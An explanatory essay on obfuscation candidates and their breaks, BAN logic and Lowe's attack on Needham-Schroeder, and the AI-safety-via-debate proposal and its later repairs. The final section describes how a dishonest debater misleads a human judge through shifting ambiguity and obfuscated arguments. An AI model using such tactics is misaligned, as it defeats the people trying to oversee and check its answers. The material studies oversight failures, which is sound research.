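This toy version of GGH13 uses ordinary numbers in place of polynomials. All arithmetic is modulo 10,007, and the secrets are 7, 5 and 4,321. To encode a value v from 0 to 6, the encoder picks a small random number r and computes (v + 7r) × 4,321. With r = 12, the value 0 becomes 2,712 and the value 1 becomes 7,033. The encoder also publishes a test number, 5 / (7 × 4,321), which equals 6,509. Multiplying 2,712 by the test number gives 60, while multiplying 7,033 by it gives 5,779. When the hidden value is zero, the secrets 7 and 4,321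 cancel and leave 5r, which is small. For any other value, a fraction with denominator 7 remains, and in this example such fractions are always large. In the full scheme, the test number cancels the secrets only in a complete product, so people can't test partial products.

### Zeroizing and annihilation attacks

The test reveals more than whether the hidden value is zero. In the toy version, the result 60 is exactly 5 × 12, because the product was too small to wrap around the modulus. With r = 13, the encoding of 0 is 2,938 and the test gives 65. An attacker who computes the greatest common divisor of 60 and 65 gets 5, which is one of the secrets.

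Cryptographers call these attacks zeroizing attacks. The paper that introduced GGH13 already described one, which ruled out some uses of the map. Jean-Sébastien Coron, Tancrède Lepoint and Mehdi Tibouchi built a second map, CLT13, from integers, but Cheon, Han and colleagues recovered all its secrets in *Cryptanalysis of the Multilinear Map over the Integers*. Coron, Lee and colleagues (2016) broke a third map, GGH15, in *Cryptanalysis of GGH15 Multilinear Maps*.

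Obfuscators seemed safe for a while, because the attacks on GGH13 generally needed encodings of zero that the attacker could go on multiplying, and Garg and colleagues had published none. They called their restricted maps "multilinear jigsaw puzzles", because users could only combine the pieces they were given. But running the obfuscated program still produced an encoding of zero whenever the output was 0.

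*Annihilation Attacks for Multilinear Maps* (Miles, Sahai and Zhandry, 2016) showed how to use these final zeros in an attack. The attacker runs the program on many inputs, collects the small numbers from the tests, and looks for a polynomial that equals zero on the numbers from one program but not on those from another. In a simplified example, the program has two input bits and the tests give t₀₀, t₀₁, t₁₀ and t₁₁. If each number is the product of a part that depends on the first bit and a part that depends on the second, then t₀₀t₁₁ − t₀₁t₁₀ = 0. A program with different matrices need not satisfy this equation, even if its outputs are the same. Miles and colleagues found two simple equivalent programs and could tell which one had been obfuscated. Telling them apart is enough to break the definition, even if the attacker never learns anything useful.

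Their attack covered several improved versions of the 2013 candidate, and others soon broke the original for some kinds of program. Coron, Lee and colleagues (2017) showed in *Zeroizing Attacks on Indistinguishability Obfuscation over CLT13* that obfuscating a program that always outputs 0 can reveal the map's secret parameters.

The most careful repair was *Secure Obfuscation in a Weak Multilinear Map Model* (Garg, Miles and colleagues, 2016). It assumes that the attacker gets all the leaked numbers and proves that he still can't find a useful relation among them. Two years later, Alice Pellet-Mary found a quantum attack that the model doesn't cover.

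| Candidate | Break | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| GGH13 map (2013) | Zeroizing attack in the original paper (2013) | Jigsaw puzzles without public encodings of zero (2013) |
| Later obfuscators using GGH13 (2014–2016) | Annihilation attack by Miles and colleagues (2016) | Obfuscator with a proof in the weak map model (2016) |
| CLT13 map (2013) | Recovery of all secrets by Cheon and colleagues (2014) | CLT15 map (2015) |
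| CLT15 map (2015) | Two attacks that recover all secrets (2015) | None known |
| GGH15 map (2015) | Attack by Coron and colleagues (2016) | Obfuscator with a proof against zeroizing attacks (2018) |

### Why people kept working on it

Like the knapsack, obfuscation went through patches that lasted a year or two, but one difference is that everybody working on it had an exact definition of what they were trying to build. In an essay about the 2001 result, Barak contrasted this with what he called "fuzzy security", where an inventor makes vague claims for a scheme, somebody breaks it, and the inventor tweaks it. Without a definition, nobody can say what the tweak has achieved. The attacks on multilinear maps showed that particular assumptions were false, but they did not change the definition of indistinguishability obfuscation.

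Cryptographers had also proved many results about what such an obfuscator could do, and most of these proofs didn't use the maps. For example, Garg and colleagues showed how to encrypt a one-bit message so that anyone who can solve a certain puzzle can read it. The sender obfuscates a program that checks a proposed solution and outputs the message if the solution is right. If the puzzle has no solution, the program rejects every input, whether the message is 0 or 1. The two possible programs are then equivalent, so nobody can tell their obfuscated versions apart and the message stays hidden. This argument works with any indistinguishability obfuscator, including those invented later.

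Oded Goldreich helped write the definition, but in his comments on Garg and colleagues he admitted that he had been very sceptical that it would be useful. By 2020 more than a hundred papers had used it. Work on making the early candidates efficient was less durable. According to the review in *A quantum algorithm for one-shot signatures* (2026), one 2014 paper cut the output size for a formula of size s from about s^10.92 to s⁵. But Miles and colleagues broke the version of that obfuscator that used GGH13.

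Meanwhile, other papers reduced what the maps had to do. The 2013 paper had already shown that obfuscating shallow circuits is enough. Its construction obfuscates a larger program by encrypting it twice with fully homomorphic encryption, under two different keys. The user runs both encrypted copies on an input and gets two encrypted answers. A small obfuscated program checks the user's work and decrypts the first answer. An equivalent program would decrypt the second answer instead, so the user can't tell which key is inside. The proof can therefore replace the two encrypted programs one at a time, each time having the small program use the key for the copy that isn't being replaced.

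In 2015 two groups showed that a suitable form of functional encryption could replace an obfuscator for shallow circuits. Functional encryption lets the holder of a special key learn one function of a message and nothing else. Huijia Lin and others then reduced the number of hidden values that the map had to multiply together from one per shuffle to a fixed number above 30 in 2016, and to five and then three in 2017. Reducing it to two would let them use ordinary pairings, which had withstood attacks since 2000.

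Barak wrote in 2016 that the existing candidates might be completely broken before his article was printed. He still expected cryptographers to find a version based on a well-studied conjecture, partly because the ideas seemed "too beautiful and profound" to collapse. Their beauty was weak evidence. The falling numbers were a better sign because they measured the distance to a tool that people already trusted.

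### How Jain, Lin and Sahai closed the gap

Jain, Lin and Sahai (2020) proved in *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions* that obfuscation for all circuits follows from four assumptions:

- Pairings on elliptic curves are secure, in the sense that someone who sees gˣ and gʸ can't tell gˣʸ from a random element of the same group.
- Learning with errors, the problem behind Regev's lattice encryption, is hard.
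- Learning parity with noise is hard over large number systems. This problem also involves equations with errors, but most of the equations are exactly right and a few are completely wrong.
- There is a generator that stretches a short random string into a longer one that looks random, although each output bit depends on only a fixed number of input bits.

Cryptographers had proposed all four assumptions for purposes unrelated to obfuscation, and the study of the third goes back to coding theory in the 1950s. The proof needs them to hold even against attackers with somewhat less than exponential time, because proofs for obfuscation tend to lose an exponential factor, as Garg, Gentry and colleagues noted in *Fully Secure Functional Encryption without Obfuscation*.

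Earlier papers had shown that the other three assumptions would be enough if someone could build a generator whose formulas may use public numbers freely but never multiply more than two secret numbers together. The limit is two because a pairing can't multiply more than that. Previous attempts to get around this limit had relied on new assumptions, and attackers had broken several of them.

Jain and colleagues start with an ordinary generator G and its secret seed σ. They publish a random table A and the disguised seed

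b = sA + e + σ,

where s is a shorter secret and e is zero in most places. Learning parity with noise implies that sA + e looks random, so b hides σ. Now consider b − sA. It equals σ except in the few places where e isn't zero. If e affects one place in 100,000 and each output of G depends on five places, then G(b − sA) is wrong in about one output in 20,000.

Computing G(b − sA) may involve multiplying five entries of s. But s is short, so the new seed has room to store products of two or three entries in advance. A product of five entries can then be computed by multiplying just two stored numbers.

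The seed still has to contain corrections for the wrong outputs, but storing one for every output would make the seed as long as the output. With a million outputs, about 50 are wrong. The corrections fit in a 1,000 × 1,000 table that has one entry per output and is zero wherever the output is right. With so few nonzero entries, the table is the product of a 1,000 × 50 table and a 50 × 1,000 table, which together contain 100,000 numbers instead of a million. Each correction is then a sum of products of two secret numbers, which a pairing can handle.

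This construction doesn't use GGH13, its competitors or the 2013 shuffles, so those maps are a dead end for this purpose. But it depends on the theorems that turn functional encryption into obfuscation, and on methods researchers developed so that weaker maps would suffice. It is a successor, by the strict definition, to those intermediate constructions, which nobody could build securely at the time. The people also overlapped. Amit Sahai was an author of the 2001 definition, the 2013 candidate, the annihilation attack, the 2016 repair and the 2020 construction.

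### What is still missing

Garg and colleagues hoped in 2013 for an obfuscator based on learning with errors alone, which is still an open problem. Ragavan, Vafa and Vaikuntanathan have since removed the need for the fourth assumption. The pairings are a more serious weakness, because a large quantum computer could break them. *Registered Attribute-Based Encryption with Publicly Verifiable Certified Deletion, Everlasting Security, and More* (2026) lists several candidates meant to resist quantum attackers, including one from 2025 that relies on a new variant of learning with errors. New assumptions have a poor record in this field. In 2021 Hopkins, Jain and Lin found counterexamples to assumptions behind two of the older candidates on that list.

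Programs for quantum computers may be even harder to obfuscate. *Separating Quantum Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Falsifiable Assumptions* (2026) rules out a common kind of security proof, in which a reduction uses an attacker without looking inside it. The paper constructs an attacker with unlimited computing power and an efficient imitation that the reduction can't distinguish from it. If the reduction worked with the real attacker, it would also work with the imitation, and together they would break the assumption efficiently. Such a reduction can therefore exist only if the assumption is false.

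The biggest problem is speed. A 2014 implementation turned a circuit of 16 OR gates into a 31-gigabyte program, and the constructions with better proofs are far slower. In *Obfuscation*, Vitalik Buterin (2026), a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, estimates that their running time grows faster than λ¹⁰, where λ is a measure of security that is usually at least 100. At λ = 100, λ¹⁰ is already 10²⁰. These constructions are so slow because they nest several kinds of encryption inside one another and repeat the whole process for every bit of the input.

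Diamond iO, a 2025 design, replaces much of this stack with simpler matrix operations. In *Obfuscation (Part II)*, Buterin calls its running time "planetary" and that of the others "galactic". It is still impractical, and it relies on much less tested lattice assumptions. Local mixing, described in *Obfuscation (Part III)*, has no reduction, so confidence in it will depend on how well it survives attack. It adds junk gates to a circuit, shuffles them, and repeatedly replaces small groups of gates with equivalent ones. The designers hope that years of attacks and fixes will make it trustworthy, as happened with hash functions, and that AI can speed this up. Buterin calls this a "wild and risky bet", since earlier attempts to protect programs by scrambling them failed. The designers do at least have a clearer target than their predecessors.

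## A logic for checking security protocols that approved a flawed one

In formal verification, people prove things about a mathematical description of a system, so the real system can still fail if the description leaves something out. A well-known example comes from research on security protocols. In 1989 three researchers published a simple logic for checking them. It exposed real flaws in several protocols, but the researchers also used it to approve one that an ordinary user of the network could defeat.

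A security protocol is a fixed exchange of messages that lets people or computers establish who they are talking to, often so they can agree on a secret key. It can fail even if nobody can break the encryption.

### The Needham-Schroeder protocol

Needham and Schroeder (1978), in *Using Encryption for Authentication in Large Networks of Computers*, proposed several protocols. They assumed that an intruder could sit on every line of the network and copy, alter, replay or invent messages. One of the protocols uses public-key encryption, and a trusted server hands out the users' public keys. When Alice wants to talk to Bob, they exchange seven messages:

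1. Alice asks the server for Bob's public key.
2. The server sends her the key together with Bob's name, signed so that nobody can alter it.
3. Alice picks a random number Na and sends Bob (Na, Alice), encrypted for Bob.
4. Bob asks the server for Alice's public key.
5. The server sends him the key together with Alice's name, also signed.
6. Bob picks a random number Nb and sends Alice (Na, Nb), encrypted for Alice.
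7. Alice sends Bob (Nb), encrypted for Bob.

Numbers like Na and Nb are called nonces, because each is used only once. When Alice gets Na back, she concludes that she has reached Bob, since only he could have read message 3. Bob likewise concludes that he has reached Alice when he gets Nb back, since only she could have read message 6. Alice and Bob could then compute a shared key from the two nonces and use it for long messages, for which public-key encryption is too slow (Paulson, 2022, *Verifying cryptographic protocols, I*).

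Needham and Schroeder warned that protocols like theirs were "prone to extremely subtle errors" and asked others to find ways of verifying them.

### A logic of belief

Eleven years later Needham helped to provide one. Burrows, Abadi and Needham (1989), in *A Logic of Authentication*, described what people now call BAN logic, after their initials. Its formulas are about what the participants are entitled to believe, for example "Alice believes that Na is fresh", where "fresh" means that nobody sent it before the current run of the protocol. Three of the rules do most of the work:

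- **Message meaning.** If P believes that only P and Q know a certain secret, and P receives a statement X combined with that secret, then P may believe that Q once said X. Similar rules cover encrypted and signed messages.
- **Nonce verification.** If P believes that Q once said X, and that X is fresh, then P may believe that Q believes X now.
- **Jurisdiction.** If P believes that Q is an authority on X, and that Q believes X, then P may believe X too.

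These rules apply to statements, but real messages consist of names, numbers and keys, so the analyst first has to translate the protocol into an "idealised" form. Message 6 contains only Na and Nb. Burrows and colleagues translated it as the statement "Nb is a secret shared by Alice and Bob", combined with the secret Na. Message 7 contains only Nb, and they translated it as "Na is a secret shared by Alice and Bob, and Bob believes that Nb is too", combined with Nb. They argued that the sender of each message would not have sent it without believing the statements in its translation. The translation has no mechanical procedure, and they noted that it requires understanding the whole protocol.

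The analyst also writes down what everybody believes at the start. Here, Alice believes that Na is fresh and is a secret between her and Bob, and Bob believes the same about Nb. The derivation for Alice is then short:

1. Alice decrypts message 6 and finds the statement "Nb is a secret shared by Alice and Bob", combined with Na.
2. She believes that only she and Bob know Na, so by message meaning she may believe that Bob once said this.
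3. Na is fresh, and anything that contains a fresh part is fresh. By nonce verification, she may believe that Bob believes it now.

The same steps applied to message 7 show that Bob may believe that Alice believes Na is a secret between them. Burrows and colleagues reported only one weakness in the protocol. Nothing in the server's messages proves that they are recent, so an intruder could replay an old public key whose private key he had stolen. They suggested adding timestamps.

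### What the logic found in other protocols

Burrows and colleagues analysed eight protocols, finding security problems in four and unnecessary steps or encryption in six. They usually found a problem because they could not complete a derivation.

In an early version of the Andrew system's handshake, for example, a client and a server that already share a key agree on a new one. The server sends the new key in the last message, which contains nothing the client knows to be fresh. Burrows and colleagues couldn't derive that the client should trust the key, and in fact an intruder could replay an old message to make the client accept an old key. Adding the client's nonce to the last message prevents the attack.

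Burrows and colleagues found two problems in a draft of X.509, an international standard. First, the sender encrypted private data before signing it, so somebody could remove the signature, add his own, and appear to have written data he had never read. Second, the draft made checking one of the timestamps optional. Suppose Charlie replays an old message from Alice to Bob, and Bob answers with a new nonce. Charlie gets Alice to start a separate session with him, uses Bob's nonce as his own, and receives it back with Alice's signature. He forwards this to Bob, who takes it as proof that the old message was recent. They suggested including Bob's name in what Alice signs.

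Not all of their advice was sound. They said one of the nonces in another protocol, Otway-Rees, didn't need encryption. According to Paulson's *The Descent of BAN*, an intruder could attack a simplified version they had recommended by posing as Bob to Alice when Bob wasn't there.

### Nessett's objection

In 1990 Dan Nessett published a deliberately flawed protocol. Alice chooses a key for talking to Bob and sends it to him signed with her private key but not encrypted, so anybody can read it using her public key. Bob then uses the key to encrypt a nonce for her. Syverson and Cervesato (2001), in *The Logic of Authentication Protocols*, go through the derivation, which ends with Alice and Bob both believing that the key is good.

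Burrows and colleagues replied, as quoted in Rubin and Honeyman's survey of the field, that Nessett had assumed Alice believes the key is secret, which contradicts her publishing it. They said that the logic doesn't reveal the contradiction, but that it is "not beyond the wit of man to notice." They had also said from the beginning that they were not trying to detect leaks of secrets.

This is a reasonable defence of the rules, since false premises can lead to false conclusions in any logic. But Syverson pointed out that a counterexample is supposed to be obvious, and that the danger is in using the same reasoning where the mistake is harder to see. The analysis of the 1978 protocol contained such a mistake, which nobody had noticed yet.

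### Lowe's attack and repair

*An attack on the Needham-Schroeder public-key authentication protocol* (Lowe, 1995) assumes that everyone already has the right public keys, which leaves only messages 3, 6 and 7 of the protocol. The attacker, here called Charlie, is a legitimate user with his own key. The attack begins when Alice contacts Charlie.

| Step | From | To | Contents | Encrypted for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
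| 1 | Alice | Charlie | Na, Alice | Charlie |
| 2 | Charlie, posing as Alice | Bob | Na, Alice | Bob |
| 3 | Bob | Alice, but Charlie intercepts it | Na, Nb | Alice |
| 4 | Charlie | Alice | Bob's message, unchanged | Alice |
| 5 | Alice | Charlie | Nb | Charlie |
| 6 | Charlie, posing as Alice | Bob | Nb | Bob |

Charlie can't read Bob's message, but it looks exactly like the reply Alice expects from Charlie, so he forwards it to her. She decrypts it and sends Nb to Charlie, who passes it to Bob. Bob then believes Alice has opened a session with him, although she has never tried to contact him. Needham and Schroeder, and later Burrows and colleagues, had suggested using the nonces to authenticate further messages. If Bob is a bank, Charlie can therefore include both nonces in a request to move £1,000 from Alice's account to his own.

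Lowe's repair adds one field, Bob's name, to Bob's reply, which becomes (Bob, Na, Nb). When Charlie forwards it, Alice sees Bob's name where she expects Charlie's and stops. Lowe described this as an instance of a rule Abadi and Needham had published in 1994, that designers should put a participant's name in a message if the message's meaning depends on who that participant is.

The following year, *Breaking and Fixing the Needham-Schroeder Public-Key Protocol Using FDR* by Lowe showed how to find the attack automatically. FDR is a model checker, a program that searches everything a small system can do for behaviour that a specification forbids. Lowe modelled Alice, Bob and an intruder who can intercept any message, read those encrypted with his own key, replay the others, and make new ones from nonces he has learned. The intruder can also take part as an ordinary user. The specification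 allowed Bob to complete a run with Alice only if she had started one with him. FDR found a sequence of eight events that leads to a violation. It found no such problem in the other direction, so Alice can rely on the protocol to confirm that Bob is there.

FDR found no attack on the repaired version, but it had only checked one run between one Alice and one Bob. Lowe then proved by hand that any attack on a larger network would imply an attack on this small one. His proof assumes that an attacker can't read or alter an encrypted message without the decryption key, so it does not apply, for instance, to ciphers that let an attacker cut an encrypted message into pieces that still decrypt properly. Backes, Pfitzmann and Waidner (2008) proved that the repaired protocol is also secure against active attacks when implemented with encryption that meets standard security definitions.

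### Where the proof went wrong

Burrows and colleagues applied their rules correctly, but their first mistake was in the translation. They had allowed an analyst to translate a message as a statement only if the recipient can conclude that the sender must have believed it. In Lowe's attack, Alice believes that she shares Na with Charlie when she sends Nb, but message 7 was translated as a statement that she shares it with Bob. The idealised message 6 also mentions Bob, whom the real message doesn't name. Lowe's repair adds his name to that message, so the 1989 proof fits the repaired protocol better than the original.

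The translation would have been justified if all users were honest, because Charlie would then have kept Na to himself. Burrows and colleagues allowed for hostile intruders but explicitly excluded an "untrustworthy principal", meaning a dishonest participant. As with Rabin's encryption scheme, the proof covered too few kinds of attack. Bob's initial belief that Nb is a secret between him and Alice also becomes false as soon as she sends it to Charlie. Nessett had pointed out the same problem, but it was much harder to see in this protocol.

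Paulson defends the Needham-Schroeder protocol by saying that people traditionally assumed criminals were outsiders. But the attack that Burrows and colleagues found on X.509 also needs Alice to start a session with a dishonest Charlie, and the remedy is also to add Bob's name. They described it in the section directly after their Needham-Schroeder analysis. They had a reason to look for an attack on X.509 because their derivation had got stuck. For Needham-Schroeder, their translation had supplied the missing statement, so the derivation went through.

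Other disputes about the logic led to similar diagnoses. BAN analyses had seemed to approve two more flawed protocols. In *An Alternate Explanation of two BAN-logic "failures"*, van Oorschot traced one error to misplaced trust in a server and the other to an incorrect translation.

### Better belief logics

Several researchers tried to repair BAN logic while keeping its main idea. In 1990 Li Gong, Needham and Raphael Yahalom separated what participants have from what they believe, so an analyst of Nessett's protocol could at least write that an outsider has the key. Abadi and Tuttle, in *A Semantics for a Logic of Authentication*, gave the formulas a more precise meaning by relating them to a model of computers exchanging messages. Van Oorschot added rules for the kind of key agreement that web browsers use.

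Syverson and van Oorschot combined these improvements in 1994 in a logic called SVO. The analyst writes down, as explicit premises, how each participant interprets the real messages, instead of writing a separate idealised protocol. This still takes judgement, but other people can see and question each interpretation. Wenbo Mao and Colin Boyd made the translation mostly mechanical, though Rubin and Honeyman noted that the method still relied on a person for part of it.

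The repairs made the logic more complicated. BAN proofs were short enough to write by hand, but the repaired logics needed automatic provers, and Paulson thought their benefits were not always clear. As late as 1999, Eaves's *Transport Level Security* applied the logic of Gong and colleagues to the protocol that protects web traffic, but he intended the proof as a teaching aid. Paulson also remembered hearing Needham call BAN logic obsolete.

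SVO is arguably a successor in the strict sense, because it depends on BAN's ideas about who sent a message and whether it is fresh. But this line of work more or less ended with SVO, and the tools researchers now use to verify protocols contain no formulas about belief.

### Modelling the intruder

Those tools come from a different tradition, which Danny Dolev and Andrew Yao began in 1983. They described exactly what an intruder can do with messages and asked whether he can ever learn a secret. Lowe defined his intruder in the same way. Burrows and colleagues cited Dolev and Yao's work as dealing with questions that they themselves had set aside.

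Paulson's inductive method connects the two traditions. He and Needham had a grant to develop a new belief logic, but in their discussions Paulson noticed that people justify protocols by working backwards. If something went wrong in step 4, something must already have gone wrong in step 3, and so on until they reach a step where nothing could have gone wrong. He therefore defined the set of all possible sequences of events, including the intruder's actions, and proved that no event can be the first to violate a property. He did this with Isabelle, a program that checks proofs, and the results hold for any number of users and runs.

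Paulson credited Needham and the BAN paper with ensuring that his models handled freshness properly, which many others ignored. But he replaced the rules and the translation, which sometimes made his work harder. For example, one argument about the freshness of a key was easy in BAN logic but much more difficult in his model.

ProVerif, which Bruno Blanchet introduced in 2001, automates much of this work. It turns the protocol and the intruder's abilities into rules such as "if the intruder has a message and a key, he can encrypt the message", and then checks whether the rules let him learn a secret. It covers any number of runs, but it simplifies the protocol in ways that can produce false alarms. Tamarin, released in 2012, starts from a violation and searches backwards for a sequence of events that could lead to it. It tracks changes over time more precisely than ProVerif, but users often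 have to supply intermediate results. Neither tool is guaranteed to finish. Newcomers to the field still begin with the 1978 protocol. *Formal Models and Techniques for Analyzing Security Protocols* (Cortier and Kremer, 2017) uses it and Lowe's attack as its running example.

In 2023 the messaging app Signal introduced PQXDH, a protocol for starting conversations that adds post-quantum encryption to the older elliptic-curve kind. Karthikeyan Bhargavan and colleagues, one of whom worked at Signal, analysed it with ProVerif and a related verification tool, CryptoVerif. They found that the specification didn't clearly separate the encodings of the two kinds of public key, so in principle somebody could pass off one kind as the other.

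They also found a weakness that resembles Lowe's attack. Bob publishes several post-quantum keys, and Alice uses one of them to send him a secret. If Charlie has stolen the private half of one key and gets Alice to use the public half, he can decrypt her secret and encrypt it again with another of Bob's keys. Alice and Bob then share a secret that Charlie also knows, and they disagree about which key protected it. The elliptic-curve layer would still protect their messages until Charlie had a quantum computer.

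Signal's users were not exposed to this, because the app used Kyber (which became ML-KEM), and Kyber mixes the public key into the secret. But the specification did not require that property, and another encryption scheme might have lacked it. Signal revised the specification, and Bhargavan and colleagues proved that the new version protects today's conversations from an attacker who records them and gets a quantum computer later. An attacker who already had a quantum computer could still impersonate users.

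## AI safety via debate and the attempts to repair it

Most alignment proposals come without theorems, so people can disagree for years about whether one is broken. "AI safety via debate" (2018), however, introduced debate with a proof of what it could achieve in principle. Two years later, experiments with human debaters exposed a weakness that the proof's assumptions had ruled out, and researchers have since published three repairs, also with proofs.

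### Two debaters and a judge

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a way to train AI systems on questions whose answers no person can check directly. Two copies of a system each answer a question, then take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which copy gave the most true, useful information. The game is zero-sum, and both copies are trained to win. After training, the system can answer questions without a debate.

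Suppose Alice and Bob are debating where somebody should go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so Bob is ahead until Alice points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time. Bob replies that an express passport takes only two weeks. Each debater looks for the most damaging reply instead of listing everything about both places, so the judge follows a single line through an enormous tree of possible arguments. If both debaters are good, that line is evidence about the whole tree, just as one game of Go between two professionals helps an amateur guess who is stronger.

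All this depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." Irving and colleagues said that only experiments could show where the claim holds.

### What debate can reach in principle

To see how far debate could extend a judge's abilities, Irving and colleagues modeled the human judge as a program H that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. On its own, H can only answer easy questions. If an AI supplies evidence x, H can settle any question whose answer is easy to check, such as whether a number has a factor below a given limit. If a second AI may reply with y, H can settle questions of the form "is there an x such that H accepts for every y?" Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for every". With a polynomial number of turns, H can decide every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems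 that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

For example, suppose Alice says that there are 26 primes below 100, when there are 25. She has to split her count into the numbers below 50 and the rest. The true counts are 15 and 10, so she must lie about at least one half. If she says 15 and 11, Bob points to the second half, and she has to split that too. After about seven splits there is one number left, say 57, which Alice has to call prime. The judge finds that it is 3 × 19, and Bob wins. For numbers up to 2^200, the debate takes 200 splits, but the judge still only does some addition and checks one number.

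But Bob has to know which half is wrong. For numbers up to 2^200, the best counting method Irving and colleagues knew of takes about 2^100 steps. Their theorem allows this because it doesn't limit the debaters' computing power. Irving and colleagues called the result an analogy and didn't expect real systems to solve everything in PSPACE. They hoped it meant that the AI's strength, rather than the judge's, would set the limit.

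They also ran a small experiment with MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits. The judge was a neural network trained to recognise digits from a few randomly chosen bright pixels. The debaters could see the whole image. One named the true digit and the other a false one, and they took turns revealing a pixel to the judge. The judge then decided which of the two digits fitted the revealed pixels better. A search program chose each move by simulating 10,000 games. Irving and colleagues counted a win for honesty only if the true digit beat all nine false ones.

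| Pixels revealed | Judge's accuracy on random pixels | Debate, liar may change the lie | Debate, liar must name a digit first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

Making the liar commit to one digit mattered a great deal. Most of the lies that still worked involved an 8 or a 9, such as passing off a 5 as an 8, probably because the debaters could reveal only bright pixels, so the honest one couldn't show the judge a gap where an 8 would have a line.

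Irving and colleagues also played an informal game in which people argued over whether a hidden photo showed a cat or a dog, and found it extremely difficult to lie. In both games, the honest debater could see the picture and knew where the lie was, and neither game included a long argument with an error that nobody could locate.

### Human debaters and obfuscated arguments

The language models of 2018 were too weak to debate, so Elizabeth Barnes and Paul Christiano tested the idea on people. The debaters argued about physics problems. The judges were online workers who had passed a test of critical reasoning but had got at least one easy physics question wrong. *Debate update* (2020) describes how the dishonest side kept finding tricks and how Barnes and Christiano changed the rules in response.

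One trick was to exploit ambiguity. Suppose a debater says early on that heavy objects sink. If the debate later turns to a large log, he can say he meant density, and if it turns to a pebble, he can say he meant weight. Barnes and Christiano answered this with cross-examination. The organisers save a copy of an AI debater each time it makes a statement, and the opponent can later ask that copy what it meant. The copy doesn't know which part of the argument the opponent attacked, so it can't choose the convenient meaning. People can't be copied, so in human debates a teammate who had seen only the earlier part answered instead. In theory, cross-examination also extended debate beyond PSPACE to a larger class, NEXP.

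Then the dishonest debaters began using obfuscated arguments, and Barnes and Christiano had no answer to them. An obfuscated argument is a long argument that both sides know is wrong, but neither can find the mistake in it.

The recipe is clearest in formal logic. Alice wants to defend a false claim F. She picks a statement A with about a 50% chance of being true and makes two claims, "A" and "if A then F". Exactly one of them is false. If A is true, the second claim is false, because F is false. If A is false, the first claim is false and the second is true, because in logic an "if" statement with a false condition is always true. Bob knows that one of the claims is false, but he doesn't know which unless he knows whether A is true.

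Alice can now defend each claim X in the same way. She picks a new uncertain statement B and claims "if B then X" and "if (if B then X) then X". Both are true when X is true, but if X is false, exactly one of them is false, and which one depends on B. If Alice's original claim is false, after ten rounds there are 1,024 claims and one is false. If Bob has to choose one to check, he has a 1 in 1,024 chance of finding it.

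The judge can't solve this problem by distrusting long arguments, because an honest Alice may also need 1,024 claims, all of them true. A dishonest Bob can then say that one of them is false but that he can't tell which. In both debates, the judge hears the same complaint and, when checking one claim, almost certainly finds it true. A rule that favours Bob in the first debate therefore also favours him in the second.

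Some obfuscated arguments are easy to recognise. In an example from Barnes and Christiano, someone denies that a large number has prime factors by claiming that there are none below some value X and none above it. A quick test shows that the number does have factors, but finding them would mean breaking RSA encryption. The honest debater can at least explain that proving the test correct is much easier than factoring. Barnes and Christiano found no such difference in the physics problems. As far as they could tell, a debater could build an obfuscated argument for every problem they had studied, but they hadn't systematically asked other experts to look for the mistakes.

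The honest arguments were also unwieldy. A physicist may rightly trust an intuition that comes from solving hundreds of problems, but explaining it to a lay judge takes many small claims. Two honest arguments had each reached about 30 claims with less than half of the argument written out. The judge often needed to be at least 99% sure about a single claim to decide correctly.

The 2018 theorem is still true, since debaters with unlimited computing power would find the mistake. But it no longer supports the proposal, because real debaters have limited computing power. Barnes and Christiano concluded that we can trust a debate only if the debaters could have found a flaw by looking in random places. This requires an argument short enough to check or robust enough to survive a few errors.

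### Doubly-efficient debate

Three years later, *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras) dropped the assumption of unlimited computing power. In its protocol, Alice writes out every step of her reasoning, Bob points to one step he says is wrong, and the judge checks only that step.

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a 2024 post about this work, uses the example of a review of studies on whether caffeine helps students learn. The review must leave out any study with clear flaws, and deciding whether a flaw is clear takes human judgement. Alice writes down what she predicts a person would say about each study. If she gets one wrong, Bob can point to it, and the person needs to look at only that study. The honest debater does only slightly more work than the review itself would take, however much computing power the dishonest one uses.

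People don't always give the same answer twice, so the main theorem of *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* allows the judge's answers to be partly random. Irving and colleagues left this case open in 2018 because a dishonest debater could present a series of individually plausible accidents that together were extremely unlikely. In the new protocol, Alice writes down a probability for each answer, and she and Bob then draw the answer together, each supplying part of a random number so that neither controls it. If Bob disputes a probability, the judge answers that question many times to estimate it. The number of repetitions doesn't depend on the length of the argument, but it grows with the square of K, a measure of how much small errors in the probabilities can change the result. Even for K = 1, the constants in the published protocol call for tens of millions of answers, so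 nobody could run it as written with a human judge, though such constants are usually much larger than necessary.

This repair keeps the competition between debaters and the judge's single check. Obfuscation is no longer a problem, because every step is written out and Bob can go through them all. But settling an argument now requires writing all of it out. A programming system, for instance, would have to document how and why each piece of its code works before anyone had questioned any of it. An AI may also reach an answer quickly using patterns from its training data, while the same answer in steps that a person can judge might be as long as the training data itself.

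Alice could instead write a short version using steps that only an AI can judge, and expand a step only when Bob challenges it. But Bob would again have to know which step to challenge, so Alice could again use obfuscated arguments. The 2024 post considers letting Bob test Alice with related problems in which he has secretly planted a solution, so that she has to show she can solve problems of that kind. This works only in some cases.

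### Prover-estimator debate

*Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) went back to expanding only part of the argument but gave Bob an easier job. He only has to estimate how likely each claim is to be true, rather than find the false one.

1. Alice answers the question, and Bob estimates how likely that answer is to be correct.
2. Alice breaks her claim into sub-claims.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the sub-claims, including how they depend on each other.
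4. Alice picks a sub-claim whose probability she thinks is wrong and says whether it is too high or too low.
5. They repeat steps 2 to 4 with that sub-claim, until they reach one that a person can judge.

Alice gets a small reward at the start if Bob's estimate favours her answer. After that, she scores by exposing his errors. In each round, she predicts whether Bob's probability for the current claim is higher or lower than his probabilities for its sub-claims imply. In the last round, the comparison is with the human's verdict instead. If she is right, she gains points in proportion to the gap, and if she is wrong about the direction, she loses points. The stakes grow by a fixed factor each round, and Bob loses whatever Alice gains.

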